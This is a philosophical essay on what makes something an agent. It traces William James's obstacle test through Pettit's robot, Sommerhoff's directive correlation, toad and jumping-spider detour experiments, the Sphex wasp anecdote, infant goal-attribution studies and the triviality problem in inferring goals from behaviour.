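# What makes something an agent: the minimal conditions for attributing agency

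## William James's test for the presence of a mind

In philosophy an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. In a loose sense almost everything is an agent, since acid acts on metal and the moon acts on the tides, but philosophers usually mean something narrower. On the prevailing view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, a being acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. This fits a person who crosses a room to shut a window. It is less helpful for a frog, a bacterium, a robot or a company, all of which seem to pursue goals, though it is far from obvious that they all have beliefs or intentions. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes this problem to philosophers' taking human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive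 account of anything simpler.

Another approach is to ask what minimal conditions a thing must meet to count as an agent rather than a mere mechanism. A mere mechanism, here, is a system whose physical workings explain its behaviour fully and explain it best, so that mentioning goals adds nothing. A frog's legs are also moved by its physical workings, so having such workings is not enough to make something a mere mechanism. The question is whether mentioning the frog's goals explains anything that an account of its nerves and muscles leaves out.

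In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James proposed a test for the presence of a mind. He needed to decide which bodily movements his textbook should cover, and was not asking about agents in general. Deliberate acts plainly belonged. But people also walk, button their coats and even say their prayers while thinking about other things, and reflexes protect the body without any thought. James conceded that the boundary of the mental is vague, but tried to make it clearer by looking at what happens when something moving toward a destination meets an obstacle.

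### Four obstacles

When a magnet is brought near iron filings on a table, the filings fly through the air and stick to it. Someone who knew no physics might attribute this to love. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card for as long as it stays there and never go around its edge to reach the magnet.

James's next example is air bubbles blown through a tube into the bottom of a pail of water. They rise to the surface and join the air above, as if they longed for it. If someone inverts a jar full of water over the pail, the bubbles rise as before and lodge under the bottom of the jar. They stay there, even though a slight deflection at the start, or a short descent to the rim after they met the glass, would free them.

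With nothing in his way, Romeo moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as an iron filing moves towards a magnet. If a wall is built between the lovers, Romeo climbs over it or finds another way round to kiss her, whereas a filing would stay pressed against whatever blocked it.

James then imagines a living frog in the water where the bubbles were. The frog soon runs short of breath and takes the shortest way to the air, straight up. If a jar is over it, the frog explores, swims back down, finds the rim and comes up outside, instead of continuing to push its nose against the glass.

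James observed that the filings follow a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accident, while the lover has a fixed end and can change his path indefinitely. The frog behaves as Romeo does and is probably the better illustration, because Romeo and iron filings differ in many other ways. The frog and the bubble start in the same place, head in the same direction and meet the same glass, so we need to explain only why the frog comes back down and the bubble doesn't.

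James concluded from these contrasts that the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them are the "mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". He thought that people already use this test to tell an intelligent performance from a mechanical one. They attribute no mind to sticks and stones because these move only when pushed, and then with no sign of choice.

### The pattern and its cause

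James's criterion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that when the obstacles change, the behaviour changes but still leads to the same outcome, which a simple experiment can test. The second is about the cause of the behaviour. James wrote that in an intelligent agent, "the idea of the yet unrealized end" and the circumstances together determine what the agent does.

James meant that the frog's idea of the air can move its legs, even if the frog never reaches the air, because the frog has that idea now. He did not mean that the future event of reaching the air affects its legs, which is impossible. The filings have no such idea. They come to rest wherever the forces on them lead, so changing the starting conditions changes the result.

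In *William James, Where All Consciousness Is Motor*, the James scholar Alexander Klein told Richard Marshall that James, in his psychological work, took consciousness to be a non-physical part of nature that regulates behaviour by forming goals and choosing actions that tend towards them. Klein adds that James denied the existence of unconscious mental states. On these views an "idea" must be conscious, which makes the causal claim very strong, because a frog that goes round a rim would have to be aware of the air it is making for. The detour alone hardly supports that. A weaker claim would be that something in the frog stands for something outside it and steers the frog, whether or not the frog is conscious.

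James saw that behaviour can serve an end without being guided by an idea of that end. Plant growth, digestion and glandular secretion all benefit the organism. He called this outward teleology (teleology is direction towards an end) and warned that it might still be the blind result of automatic mechanism, as most people supposed it was. Usefulness is therefore weaker evidence of a mind than a detour is, and even detours were open to dispute as evidence, since physiologists had reported them in frogs without cerebral hemispheres.

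In a later chapter of the same book, James defines instinct as the faculty of producing certain ends without foreseeing them and without earlier training. A fly lays her eggs on the particular leaf or bit of carrion that can trigger her egg-laying, and she need not know about the maggot that will feed there. In his account, a cat chases mice and avoids fire because it reacts to the particular running thing or flame in front of it. James thinks it unlikely that the cat has any notion of self or of preservation, though a naturalist may class both habits as self-preservation.

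He then compares an insect with a hen. The insect lays her eggs where she will never see them hatch, so she must always lay them blindly. A hen who has already hatched one brood can hardly sit on her second nest as blindly, because she now has some expectation of chicks. If James is right, an idea of the goal guides her only on the second nest, though she may sit on both in exactly the same way. This makes it hard to infer the cause of the behaviour from the behaviour alone.

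The cause can also be present without the behaviour. If Romeo is chained to a cell wall, he still wants Juliet and thinks of her, but he goes nowhere. What he would do if unchained is better evidence of his desire than what he does in the cell.

James put less weight on his test than the phrase "mark and criterion" suggests. He reports an argument by the German writer Liebmann that a clock that runs slow never notices its error or tries to correct it, whereas a person who has just said that twice four is two does. An obvious reply is that a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room by switching on the heating when the room cools. James declined to say whether Liebmann had argued well. He quoted him, along with several physiologists, to show that they all relied on the principle that actions are indubitable expressions of mind only if they serve an end and show a choice of means. James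 adopted that principle to mark out the subject-matter of his book. A few wrong verdicts matter less for that purpose than for an account of what makes something an agent, which also needs more exact terms.

### Ends, means and representations

Suppose a man runs out of milk and walks to the corner shop to buy more. His end, or goal, is the outcome his behaviour aims at, which is having milk in the house. His means are the things he does to bring that about, such as walking and paying. In ordinary speech his shoes and money are also means, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reserves the word for actions, intentions and choices, and that sense is more useful here.

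He also believes that the shop is open. This belief is a representation, an inner state that stands for some condition of the world, guides behaviour accordingly, and can be wrong. If the shop has been closed since six when he arrives, his mistaken belief explains why he went there, rather than the real opening hours.

Means-end coherence is a fit between an agent's goals, representations and actions. A coherent agent does what it represents as bringing about its goals, and does not act so as to defeat them. An agent can be coherent and wrong, like a man who goes to a shop for milk without knowing that it is closed. He is incoherent if he intends to get milk tonight, believes that he will get it only if he now forms the intention to go out, and does not form that intention. Both the "only if" and the "now" are needed for this to be incoherent. If he thinks a neighbour could lend him a pint,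 he can coherently decide against the shop, and if he thinks the shop stays open until ten, he can coherently leave the decision for later.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), uses the word more loosely, for the idea that an agent should not act in self-undermining ways. This idea would also count against a man who buys milk to please his family and pours it away an hour later to save space in the fridge.

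### Pettit's robot

In *Five elements of group agency*, Philip Pettit (2023) builds a definition from these ideas that requires neither consciousness nor language. He argues that pursuing a purpose is not enough for agency, because it would implausibly make an agent of a sunflower, which reliably turns to keep facing the sun. The sunflower copes with only one sort of variation, the sun's changing angle, whereas an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through more significant changes and adjust what it does to suit them. Pettit leaves it to intuition how much more significant those changes must be, so the line between the sunflower and the simplest agent is not sharp.

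His example of something that qualifies is a simple robot whose one job is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table top upright. Its receptors continually scan the objects, and it has wheels for moving and parts for grasping and lifting. When a bottle is on its side, the robot moves to it, takes hold and stands it on its base, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction.

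The robot's goal is to have every object upright, since that is the outcome it reliably works towards in all these arrangements. Its representations are the states its receptors produce, which vary with the state of the table. A bottle lying at the left edge produces one state, for example, and a bottle standing in the middle produces another. These states must also shape what the robot does, throughout its movement, so as to achieve the goal. Pettit leaves open what kind of states they are. In his summary, an agent is a system that reliably acts to fulfil its desires according to beliefs it reliably forms, and he is willing to apply those words to the robot.

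An observer can check most of this from outside by moving the bottle, turning it to point the other way or replacing it with a cup, and seeing whether the object still ends up standing. The observer can also interfere with what the robot senses. Pettit remarks that certain lighting may mislead the robot about an object's position. This sort of failure is informative because a robot that acts on its representations should then reach for where the bottle seems to be. The robot may also perceive the table correctly and still knock a bottle off the edge. Neither failure disqualifies it as an agent so long as it is reliable in normal circumstances, and Pettit requires independent criteria for what is normal. Otherwise an observer could excuse any machine's failures by calling each one a special case.

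The definition covers what a system would do as well as what it does. Pettit gives the example of a crowd on a beach who form a chain into the water and save a drowning child. Nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan such helpful people would have come up with. Pettit considers a company an agent, but not the crowd, however purposeful it looked, because a company has established procedures for working out how to pursue its purposes as circumstances change.

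Pettit keeps James's fixed end and variable means, but he requires the cause to be representations of the surroundings rather than an idea of the end, which is a less demanding condition. The end can lie in how the system is disposed to respond to them. The frog under the jar could meet Pettit's condition if some state in it registered where the glass was and steered it accordingly, whether or not the frog had any thought of air.

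Some philosophers think that even this is the wrong requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival account by Barandiaran and colleagues, on which organisms as simple as bacteria are agents because they regulate their own interactions with the environment and keep themselves in existence. They don't have to represent a goal. If Barandiaran and colleagues are right, Pettit's definition wrongly excludes the bacterium and wrongly includes the robot, which has no metabolism to maintain.

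### Inclination, justification and fact

People who disagree about whether the robot is an agent may not be answering the same question. Some are reporting an inclination to see it as one, and people form such inclinations easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Heider and Simmel from 1944 on how readily people explain even the movements of animated objects by desires, beliefs and intentions. Attributing "love" for the magnet to the filings likewise reflects an inclination in the onlooker, not a property of the filings.

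Daniel Dennett holds that an onlooker is justified in treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so supports successful predictions of its behaviour. Others require that this description give the best explanation of the behaviour, which can be hard to judge. Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation by drives, which need not involve representations, sometimes does as well as a plausible explanation by desires.

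Most proponents of the standard theory are realists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has the right internal states with the right contents, whether or not an observer finds it useful to attribute them. Donald Davidson was stricter and thought that only creatures with language qualify. On Dennett's view, once attributing beliefs and desires to a system successfully predicts its behavior, there is little more to find out about whether it has them.

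For a realist, whether we have good grounds for calling something an agent is a separate question from whether it is one. A visitor who watches a toy truck steer around the chairs may have good grounds for calling it an agent but be wrong, because a child behind the sofa is holding the controls. A frog asleep on a stone may be an agent even though it gives the visitor no grounds for calling it one. James appealed to how everyone in fact judges, offered a criterion for judging well, and made a claim about what goes on inside the agent, without marking the shifts between these questions.

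We start with behaviour, changing the obstacles to see whether the end stays fixed and ruling out goals that only the observer supplies. We then examine how the system works, asking whether sensing and correcting are enough for agency, whether the system represents its surroundings, and whether its goal and representation together produce what it does. Finally, we ask how coherent an agent must be, whether its organisation is its own, and whether anything that passes has a mind, as James took for granted.

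## Changing the obstacles to see whether the end stays fixed

To run James's test, an observer first names a candidate end, before the trial starts, because otherwise anything the system does can pass for success. For the frog under the jar, the end might be getting its nose into the air. The observer then lists ways to disturb the system, such as putting something in its way, starting it from a different place, moving the thing it seems to be after, or taking away its usual means. James reports an example of the last kind, in which a headless frog uses its right foot to wipe acid off its right knee. If a physiologist has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one instead.

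After each disturbance, a system that follows a fixed path should make the same movement as before and get a different result, whereas a system with a fixed end should change its movement and get the same result. If the frog without a right foot is following a fixed path, its stump should wave in empty air, which James says sometimes happens. If it has a fixed end, it should wipe with another limb.

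The observer has to record the movements as well as the results. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* criticises behaviourist psychologists for often using boxes that counted an animal's lever presses automatically. The counter registers a press the same way whichever paw the animal used, so the experimenter loses the variation in means that James was interested in.

A system can also reach an end by luck. A frog thrashing about at random under the jar would probably find the rim eventually. Lee and McShea (2020) point out in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that something wandering at random in one or two dimensions will eventually reach any given spot, unless a boundary or repelling force keeps it away. Reaching the end is therefore weak evidence of goal-directedness unless the system gets there more often or more quickly than it would by chance.

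### Persistence, plasticity and directive correlation

Changing the obstacles tests for what philosophers of biology call persistence and plasticity. Persistence is reaching the same end despite disturbance, and plasticity is reaching it by different routes or from different starting points. A homing torpedo is persistent if it turns back towards the target ship after the noise of passing whales draws it off course. It is plastic if it finds the ship whether launched from the south or the west.

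Lee and McShea devised measures of persistence and plasticity. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after being knocked off course. They measure plasticity by how much longer the system's path gets as it starts further away, compared with the path of something that heads straight for the goal. They tried the measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant and on a person following a gradient of heat. The two properties seemed partly independent, and both came in degrees. Lee and McShea deliberately set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

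The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff had offered a more formal account in *Analytical Biology* (1950). His idea, which he called directive correlation, is that the response varies with the environment in such a way that the goal condition comes about regardless. In a simplified form, let *e* be the state of the environment at some moment, *r* the system's response at that moment, and *G* the goal condition, which comes later. Write *G*(*e*, *r*) when *e* and *r* together bring about *G*, and *r*(*e*) for the response that the system would make in environment *e*. The response is directively correlated with the environment over a set *E* of possible environments if:

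1. some earlier condition *c* affects both *e* and *r*, so that a change in *c* would have changed both;
2. *G*(*e*, *r*(*e*)) holds for every *e* in *E*;
3. *G*(*e*, *r*(*e*′)) fails for any two different environments *e* and *e*′ in *E*, so that the response suited to one would not have worked in the other.

Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, turned right if it had gone right, and kept straight on if the gazelle had. Three possible directions for each animal make nine combinations, and we can suppose that only the three in which the directions match end in a catch. The gazelle's first movement is the earlier condition *c*. It determines where the gazelle will be a moment later and, because the cheetah sees it, where the cheetah will be too. If the cheetah would match the gazelle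 in all three cases, its running is directively correlated with the gazelle's over those cases, even though only one of them happens in any actual chase.

The third condition excludes things that stay the same whatever happens. A boulder stays put in rain, wind and snow, but it behaves the same way in each, so it has no directive correlation with the weather. As stated, the condition is probably too strict. The frog can leave the jar at any point on the rim, so a dive that works with the jar in one position may also work if the jar is an inch to the left. A looser version would require only that no single response works across the whole range of circumstances.

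Applied to James's own cases, the procedure gives these results:

| System | Candidate end | Obstacle | Does the movement change to suit it? | Does the system reach the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | Touching the magnet | Card over the poles | No | No |
| Bubbles | Open air | Inverted jar | No | No |
| Romeo | Juliet's lips | Wall | Yes, he climbs it or goes round | Yes |
| Frog | Open air | Inverted jar | Yes, it swims down to the rim | Yes |

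Each row compares only two environments, one with the obstacle and one without. That is enough to distinguish Romeo from the filings, but two is very few for a claim about what a system would do in general. Biologists have since tested real animals in larger sets of environments.

### Toads and spiders

Thomas Collett's experiments at the University of Sussex come closest to the lovers' wall. For *Do toads plan routes?* (1982), he put green toads on one side of a picket fence and live mealworms on the other, and noted which way each toad set off. He used about ten toads and between 50 and 100 trials for most arrangements.

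When one short fence stood between them and some worms, toads often went round the end, as Romeo would. Collett placed the worms either 10 or 22 centimetres behind the fence and added screens that hid them once the toad had taken a step or two. At the end of the detour, the toads turned to face different points depending on where the worms had been, so they must have registered the distance before they left rather than just groping along the fence. When Collett opened a 5.5-centimetre gap in a 20-centimetre fence, toads aimed for the gap in 90% of their approaches.

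Collett then put a second, unbroken fence behind the one with the gap, so the sensible route was now around both. Toads still headed for the gap about half the time. When he joined the ends of the two fences, so that a toad entering the gap could only go back out through it, toads went in just as often.

Poor eyesight doesn't explain this, because gaps in the rear fence affected which way the toads went. Collett concluded that a toad follows rules about local features, roughly that it should aim for the most noticeable gap (counting the ends of the fence as gaps) and head straight for the prey if no gap is suitable. It follows these rules whether or not they will get it to the worm. With a single fence they usually do, so a single-fence experiment can't show whether a toad is looking for a clear route or is drawn to gaps.

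Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, do better on a comparable problem. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, put each spider on top of a small tower, from which it could see a lure, a dead spider hanging above one of two dishes. A bent metal rod led to each dish. To reach either rod, the spider had to climb down and cross the floor, where it could no longer see the lure. The experimenters chose at random which dish had the lure and wiped the apparatus with acetone between trials to remove any scent trail. They tested 624 spiders once each, across 12 arrangements, and counted the first rod a spider touched as its choice.

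Most of the spiders that chose a rod chose the one leading to the lure. The 12 arrangements formed six pairs, and the preference was statistically significant in five of them. In the sixth, very few spiders chose either rod when the lure was in one of the positions. Some of the correct routes began with a walk directly away from the lure, and some took the spider past the start of the wrong rod. Tarsitano and Jackson looked for a simple rule that would account for the choices, such as a preference for clockwise routes, and didn't find one. This is better evidence of a fixed end than the toads' behavior, though it depends on whether the experimenters looked for the right rules. They also warned against comparing the spiders too closely with toads, because the spiders had no straight path to the lure but also no barrier to get round.

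A later experiment varied the end as well as the obstacle. Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, stood the tower in a pan of water, which these spiders avoid. A roundabout walkway always led to the prey, and in half the trials a direct causeway did too. When the causeway was there, 49 of 60 spiders went straight for it, and when it was missing, 38 of 60 went to the start of the walkway. In another 49 trials, with bits of dead leaf in place of the prey, no spider took the walkway.

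The leaves control for the possibility that *Portia* likes walkways and takes one whenever there is no better way off the platform. The evidence for persistence is weaker. Of the 38 spiders that set off on the detour when they needed it, only 12 reached the end within 45 minutes without doubling back. Choosing a suitable means and sticking with it seem to be separate accomplishments, so a test that measures only one can give a misleading picture of the animal.

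### Balls, rivers and droplets

Some things that nobody would call agents also pass this test. A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and rolls back if pushed, so it is both persistent and plastic. Lee and McShea use the ball to illustrate what philosophers call the problem of overbreadth, where a definition includes too much. The ball even meets the three conditions for directive correlation given above, since the force on it varies with its position, always pulls it back towards the centre, and would be in the wrong direction if the ball were on the other side.

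A river flows around a boulder and continues to the sea. If someone dams it, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point, then continues as before. This looks a lot like increasing effort to reach a goal.

A drop of oil can solve a maze in a way that would lead people to credit a rat with knowing where it was going. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (2010), Lagzi, Soh and colleagues placed droplets at the entrance of a small maze with a source of acid at one of its exits, and the droplets found the shortest path through. According to Neatorama's *Humans and rats can traverse a maze and so can a drop of oil* (2010), the trip took about a minute, and one droplet went astray twice and corrected itself.

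*Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010), a news release from the American Chemical Society, attributes the droplets' movement to a gradient of acidity that acid at the exit sets up through the maze. The droplets contain a weak acid, and the difference in acidity around them starts flows that push them along the gradient. Because the acid can spread only through the open channels, the gradient already follows the shortest open route, and a droplet only has to move towards stronger acid at each point.

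One response is to look for better obstacles. If we cut a dent into the side of the bowl, a slow ball will settle in it and stay there, like a bubble under James's jar. The river Jordan never reaches the ocean because it runs into the Dead Sea, which lies far below sea level and has no outlet. The droplet is harder to trap because the walls that block it also block the acid. But if one wall had a window that let acid through and kept oil out, the droplet should drift up to the window and stay there, just as the filings stay pressed against the card. In each case the thing is moving down some slope, and we can expose this by making the slope lead somewhere other than the supposed end, as Collett's double fence did with the toad.

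This helps, but the verdict still depends on which obstacles the observer thinks to try. A ball in a smooth bowl would keep passing if nobody ever dented the bowl. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel wanted to exclude the ball by definition. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that Nagel added a further requirement to persistence and plasticity, which he took from Sommerhoff and called orthogonality. The disturbance and the response must be independent, in the sense that physical law alone does not tie one to the other. The ball fails this requirement because its distance up the side of a given bowl fixes the strength of the force pulling it back. The frog's legs could move in many ways while the glass is in a given place, so if they move in the way that gets the frog out, something about how the frog is organised must account for it.

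Okasha calls the requirement somewhat obscure, and it is hard to apply with confidence. The frog's nerves obey physical laws too, so the position of the glass and the complete state of the frog presumably determine what its legs will do. We could change what the legs do by altering the nerves and leaving the glass alone, but we could also change what the ball does by coating it with glue and leaving the bowl alone. Nagel could answer that glue only adds a new force to the existing one, whereas changing the nerves alters the response itself. I think this is roughly right, but it requires us to say which parts of a system do the responding. That is hard to say for the droplet. Its motion follows from the surrounding acidity by ordinary chemistry, which makes it look like the ball, but it can't move without the weak acid it contains.

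On Lee and McShea's reading, Nagel also held that in a goal-directed system, a change in some parts causes other parts to change to compensate. The ball has no parts that do this. The biologist Ernst Mayr instead required an internal program, such as a genetic one, that guides the process to its endpoint. Nagel objected that nobody watching an animal can see its program, so our judgements about its goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses how we can tell that a process is goal-directed with what makes it so. If Okasha is right, the obstacle test can be good evidence of goal-directedness without defining it, and its false positives are a less serious problem than they seem.

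Another kind of repair adds a condition about timing. *Mistakes in action*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology, proposes that goal-directed actions must occur when the organism requires them and not at other times. The ball rolls down whenever it can, and it makes no sense to say that it rolled down when it didn't need to. *Portia*, by contrast, ignores the walkway when it leads only to leaves. This does seem to mark a real difference, but it assumes that we can already say what a system requires. Someone who thinks the ball is goal-directed could insist that it requires nothing except to be at the bottom.

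### The wasp and the cricket

No system reaches its end under all conditions. Romeo, for example, could not reach Juliet if his enemies sealed him in a vault. The question is therefore how many obstacles a system must overcome to pass the test, and which ones. Philosophers usually discuss this using the example of a digger wasp called *Sphex*.

The wasp paralyses a cricket and takes it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to inspect the place, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in for another inspection. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times in a row, and the wasp never took the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter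 both quoted it, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to be mechanical.

Pettit draws on the same story and holds that the wasp lacks what he calls contextual resilience, the capacity to keep acting in ways that suit the goal as the context changes. The wasp's routine works under ordinary conditions, but a trivial change reportedly traps her in it.

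This account of the wasps' behavior is at best half right. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. A few lines later, Fabre reported that wasps in another colony of the same species fell for the trick two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. At a third site, they fell for it every time. Fabre believed that God had fixed each species' instincts, and he treated the quicker wasps as exceptions.

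Other observers got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex* on several days, and she took her grasshopper directly inside after they had moved it four times, then four times again, and seven times on the last day. Wooldridge probably took his account from a popular biology book that mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out. In the most systematic trial that Keijzer found, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different positions in 1985. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons.

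So Pettit's verdict fits only some wasps, even within one species. The word "trivial" also needs some care, because Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, since prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck. Another researcher, Walter Teschner, noticed that some related wasps use the visit to turn round underground, so a wasp that skipped it would have to learn a new way of turning. One wasp he watched had dug her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept slipping away before she could turn and grab it. After six failures she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and held it back with her legs as she turned. Nobody had set up this obstacle, and her way of dealing with it seems to have been her own.

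Even Fabre's most stubborn wasp was not much like an iron filing. All forty times he moved the cricket, she found it and brought it back to the entrance. She succeeded each time if the candidate end is having the cricket at the entrance, and failed only if it is having the cricket inside. When Brockmann finished by putting the prey back where the wasp had left it, the wasp always took it in.

Forty repetitions of one disturbance are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only how the wasp copes with a displaced cricket. In the 1930s and 40s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends and his future wife replaced a related wasp's burrows with plaster ones, which let them change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp adjusted how much food she brought to what she had found on her morning inspection, and she could keep track of several nests at once. On that evidence she has a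 good deal of contextual resilience, at least in feeding her young.

The number of disturbances matters less than whether they distinguish the proposed end from a simpler rule that usually produces the same result. A few trials with a double fence showed that toads are drawn to gaps, which a hundred trials with a single fence would never have shown. There is no fixed number of trials after which an observer can stop, and there may always be a simpler rule that nobody has thought of. But each rule that fails to predict the behaviour makes it more reasonable to conclude that the end is fixed.

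Keijzer suspects that the story survives because people stop seeing a thing as animate when they find they can control it, and Fabre completely controls the wasp in the story. If so, readers who take the story as proof that the wasp is a mere mechanism are partly reacting to Fabre's control over her, which is poor evidence about what guides her behaviour.

### Systematic and random failure

How much a failure counts against a system also depends on whether the failure is systematic or random, a distinction Pettit draws. On his account, an agent is systematically perturbable, which means that when it falls short, some identifiable factor threw it off, as odd lighting might throw off his bottle-righting robot. If a robot knocked over every third bottle for no reason anyone could find, we could not set the failures aside as the result of interference, and we would have less reason to think that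 the robot was working towards upright bottles in the first place.

Tarsitano and Jackson's spiders are an example of systematic failure. Between eleven in the morning and three in the afternoon, only 5 of 64 spiders touched either rod. In the wild these spiders are most active in the early morning and late afternoon, so there is independent reason, as Pettit requires, to think that the midday spiders were not hunting. Someone who had tested them only at midday would have wrongly concluded that *Portia* can't make detours.

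The toads also failed systematically, and their failure is much harder to explain away. Nothing was interfering with them. They were hungry enough to try to push through the palings, could see the rear fence, and had registered where the worms were. They went into the cage because of the same attraction to gaps that takes them around a single fence, so their failure is evidence about how they normally get to their prey.

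## Telling a real goal from one read into the behaviour

Someone who watched Collett's toads at a single fence would probably have said, wrongly, that they were looking for a way round to the worms. People make such judgements quickly, even about things much less lifelike than toads.

### Triangles, circles and boxes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, used a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs, moved a short distance between exposures. They showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described living things, usually people and in two cases birds. In a typical account, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room and then escapes with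 the man she prefers. The remaining woman kept almost entirely to geometry, but eventually called the large triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to treat the shapes as people and asked what kind of person each one was. Of these women, 35 described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied more and had different plots. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner who slips out of his cell.

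This agreement is evidence about viewers. Heider and Simmel wrote that they were studying how the response depends on what is on the screen, not whether it was correct. The cardboard had no goals. As with the toy truck and the child behind the sofa, the goals behind its movements belonged to someone else, in this case the people making the film. Their goals were different from the ones viewers saw, such as stealing a girlfriend.

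People start reading goals into behaviour in infancy. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) habituated twelve-month-olds to a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle, which means they repeated the event until the infants lost interest. They then removed the barrier and timed how long the infants looked at what the circle did next, since infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect. The infants looked longer when the circle made its old jump than when it went straight across, although the jump was more familiar. Other infants, who had seen the circle jump with nothing in its way from the start, showed no such difference. It seems that the first group had taken the circle to be heading for the larger one and expected it to go by the shortest available path.

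An earlier report had suggested that infants of six and a half months attribute goals only to humans and humanlike things. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, tested this with a plain moving box. The box's approach varied slightly, but it always took one of the efficient routes available, and the infants treated it as having a goal. Csibra concluded that variable behaviour is the most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed agent. Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, reported that infants attributed a goal to a box at five months.

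Csibra's cue is close to James's variable means, so infants apply something like James's test before they can talk. This helps explain why the test feels right to adults, but it gives no independent reason to trust the test. The box passes the test but has no goal, because the experimenters arranged its routes. Outside laboratories, the cue probably works well, because most things that vary their routes to the same place are animals.

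It is also unclear how much the infants attribute. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), from the same research group, gives two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions an outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions the chicken's mental state. The paper argues that infants begin with the first type of explanation and only later build the second on it. An infant could therefore be right that a thing's movement is directed at an outcome without having any view about whether the thing has desires.

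### The triviality problem

The infants in these studies seem to stop attributing a goal when the movement would be an inefficient way to reach it. Adults reason similarly, and Schachner and Carey (2013) describe inefficient movement as evidence against a proposed goal. They add, however, that people all over the world watch dances and rituals. Twenty small leaps are an inefficient way to cross a stage, but a dancer's goal may be the leaps themselves. If a movement can be its own goal, we can find a goal for any movement, however inefficient.

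The construction is short. Suppose that we know what a system does in every possible situation, and write π(*s*) for what it does in situation *s*. Now define a reward function *R*, which gives each action *a* in each situation a score:

*R*(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

If a goal scores 1 for whatever a system does and 0 for anything else, the system always gets the highest possible score. An iron filing drawn to a magnet covered by a card scores 1 for pressing against the card and would score 0 for going round it. A simpler goal scores every action 0, which makes every action as good as any other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock.

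If having a goal only means that a thing's behaviour maximises some function, then everything has goals, and calling something goal-directed tells us nothing about it. This is the triviality problem. Testing the system with more obstacles doesn't solve it, because the function can be chosen to fit the system's whole policy, π, which already includes its response to each obstacle.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that dismissing these goals as contrived and preferring simple ones doesn't work either. It considers an observer who knows everything a person would do and wants to infer the person's goals. Because the person may be irrational, the observer has to divide the behaviour into a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes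 all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what the person does.

Many pairs are compatible with any behaviour, and three of them are easy to write down:

1. a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with the function *R* above;
2. a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with *R* multiplied by −1;
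3. a planner that ignores rewards and produces π regardless, paired with a reward of 0 for everything.

Whenever a sensible account explains behaviour by a goal, the opposite goal, pursued perfectly badly, explains it too. Romeo might climb the wall because he wants to reach Juliet and is good at it, or because he wants above all to keep away from her and is perfectly bad at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of each pair by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three pairs in the list consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. A sensible account of a person has to include more, such as how far an irrelevant number sways her when she decides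 what to pay for chocolate, and whether it sways her as much over wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments that this makes the sensible account longer. They don't need those arguments to show that the mirror image is practically as short as the sensible account, because they differ only by two minus signs.

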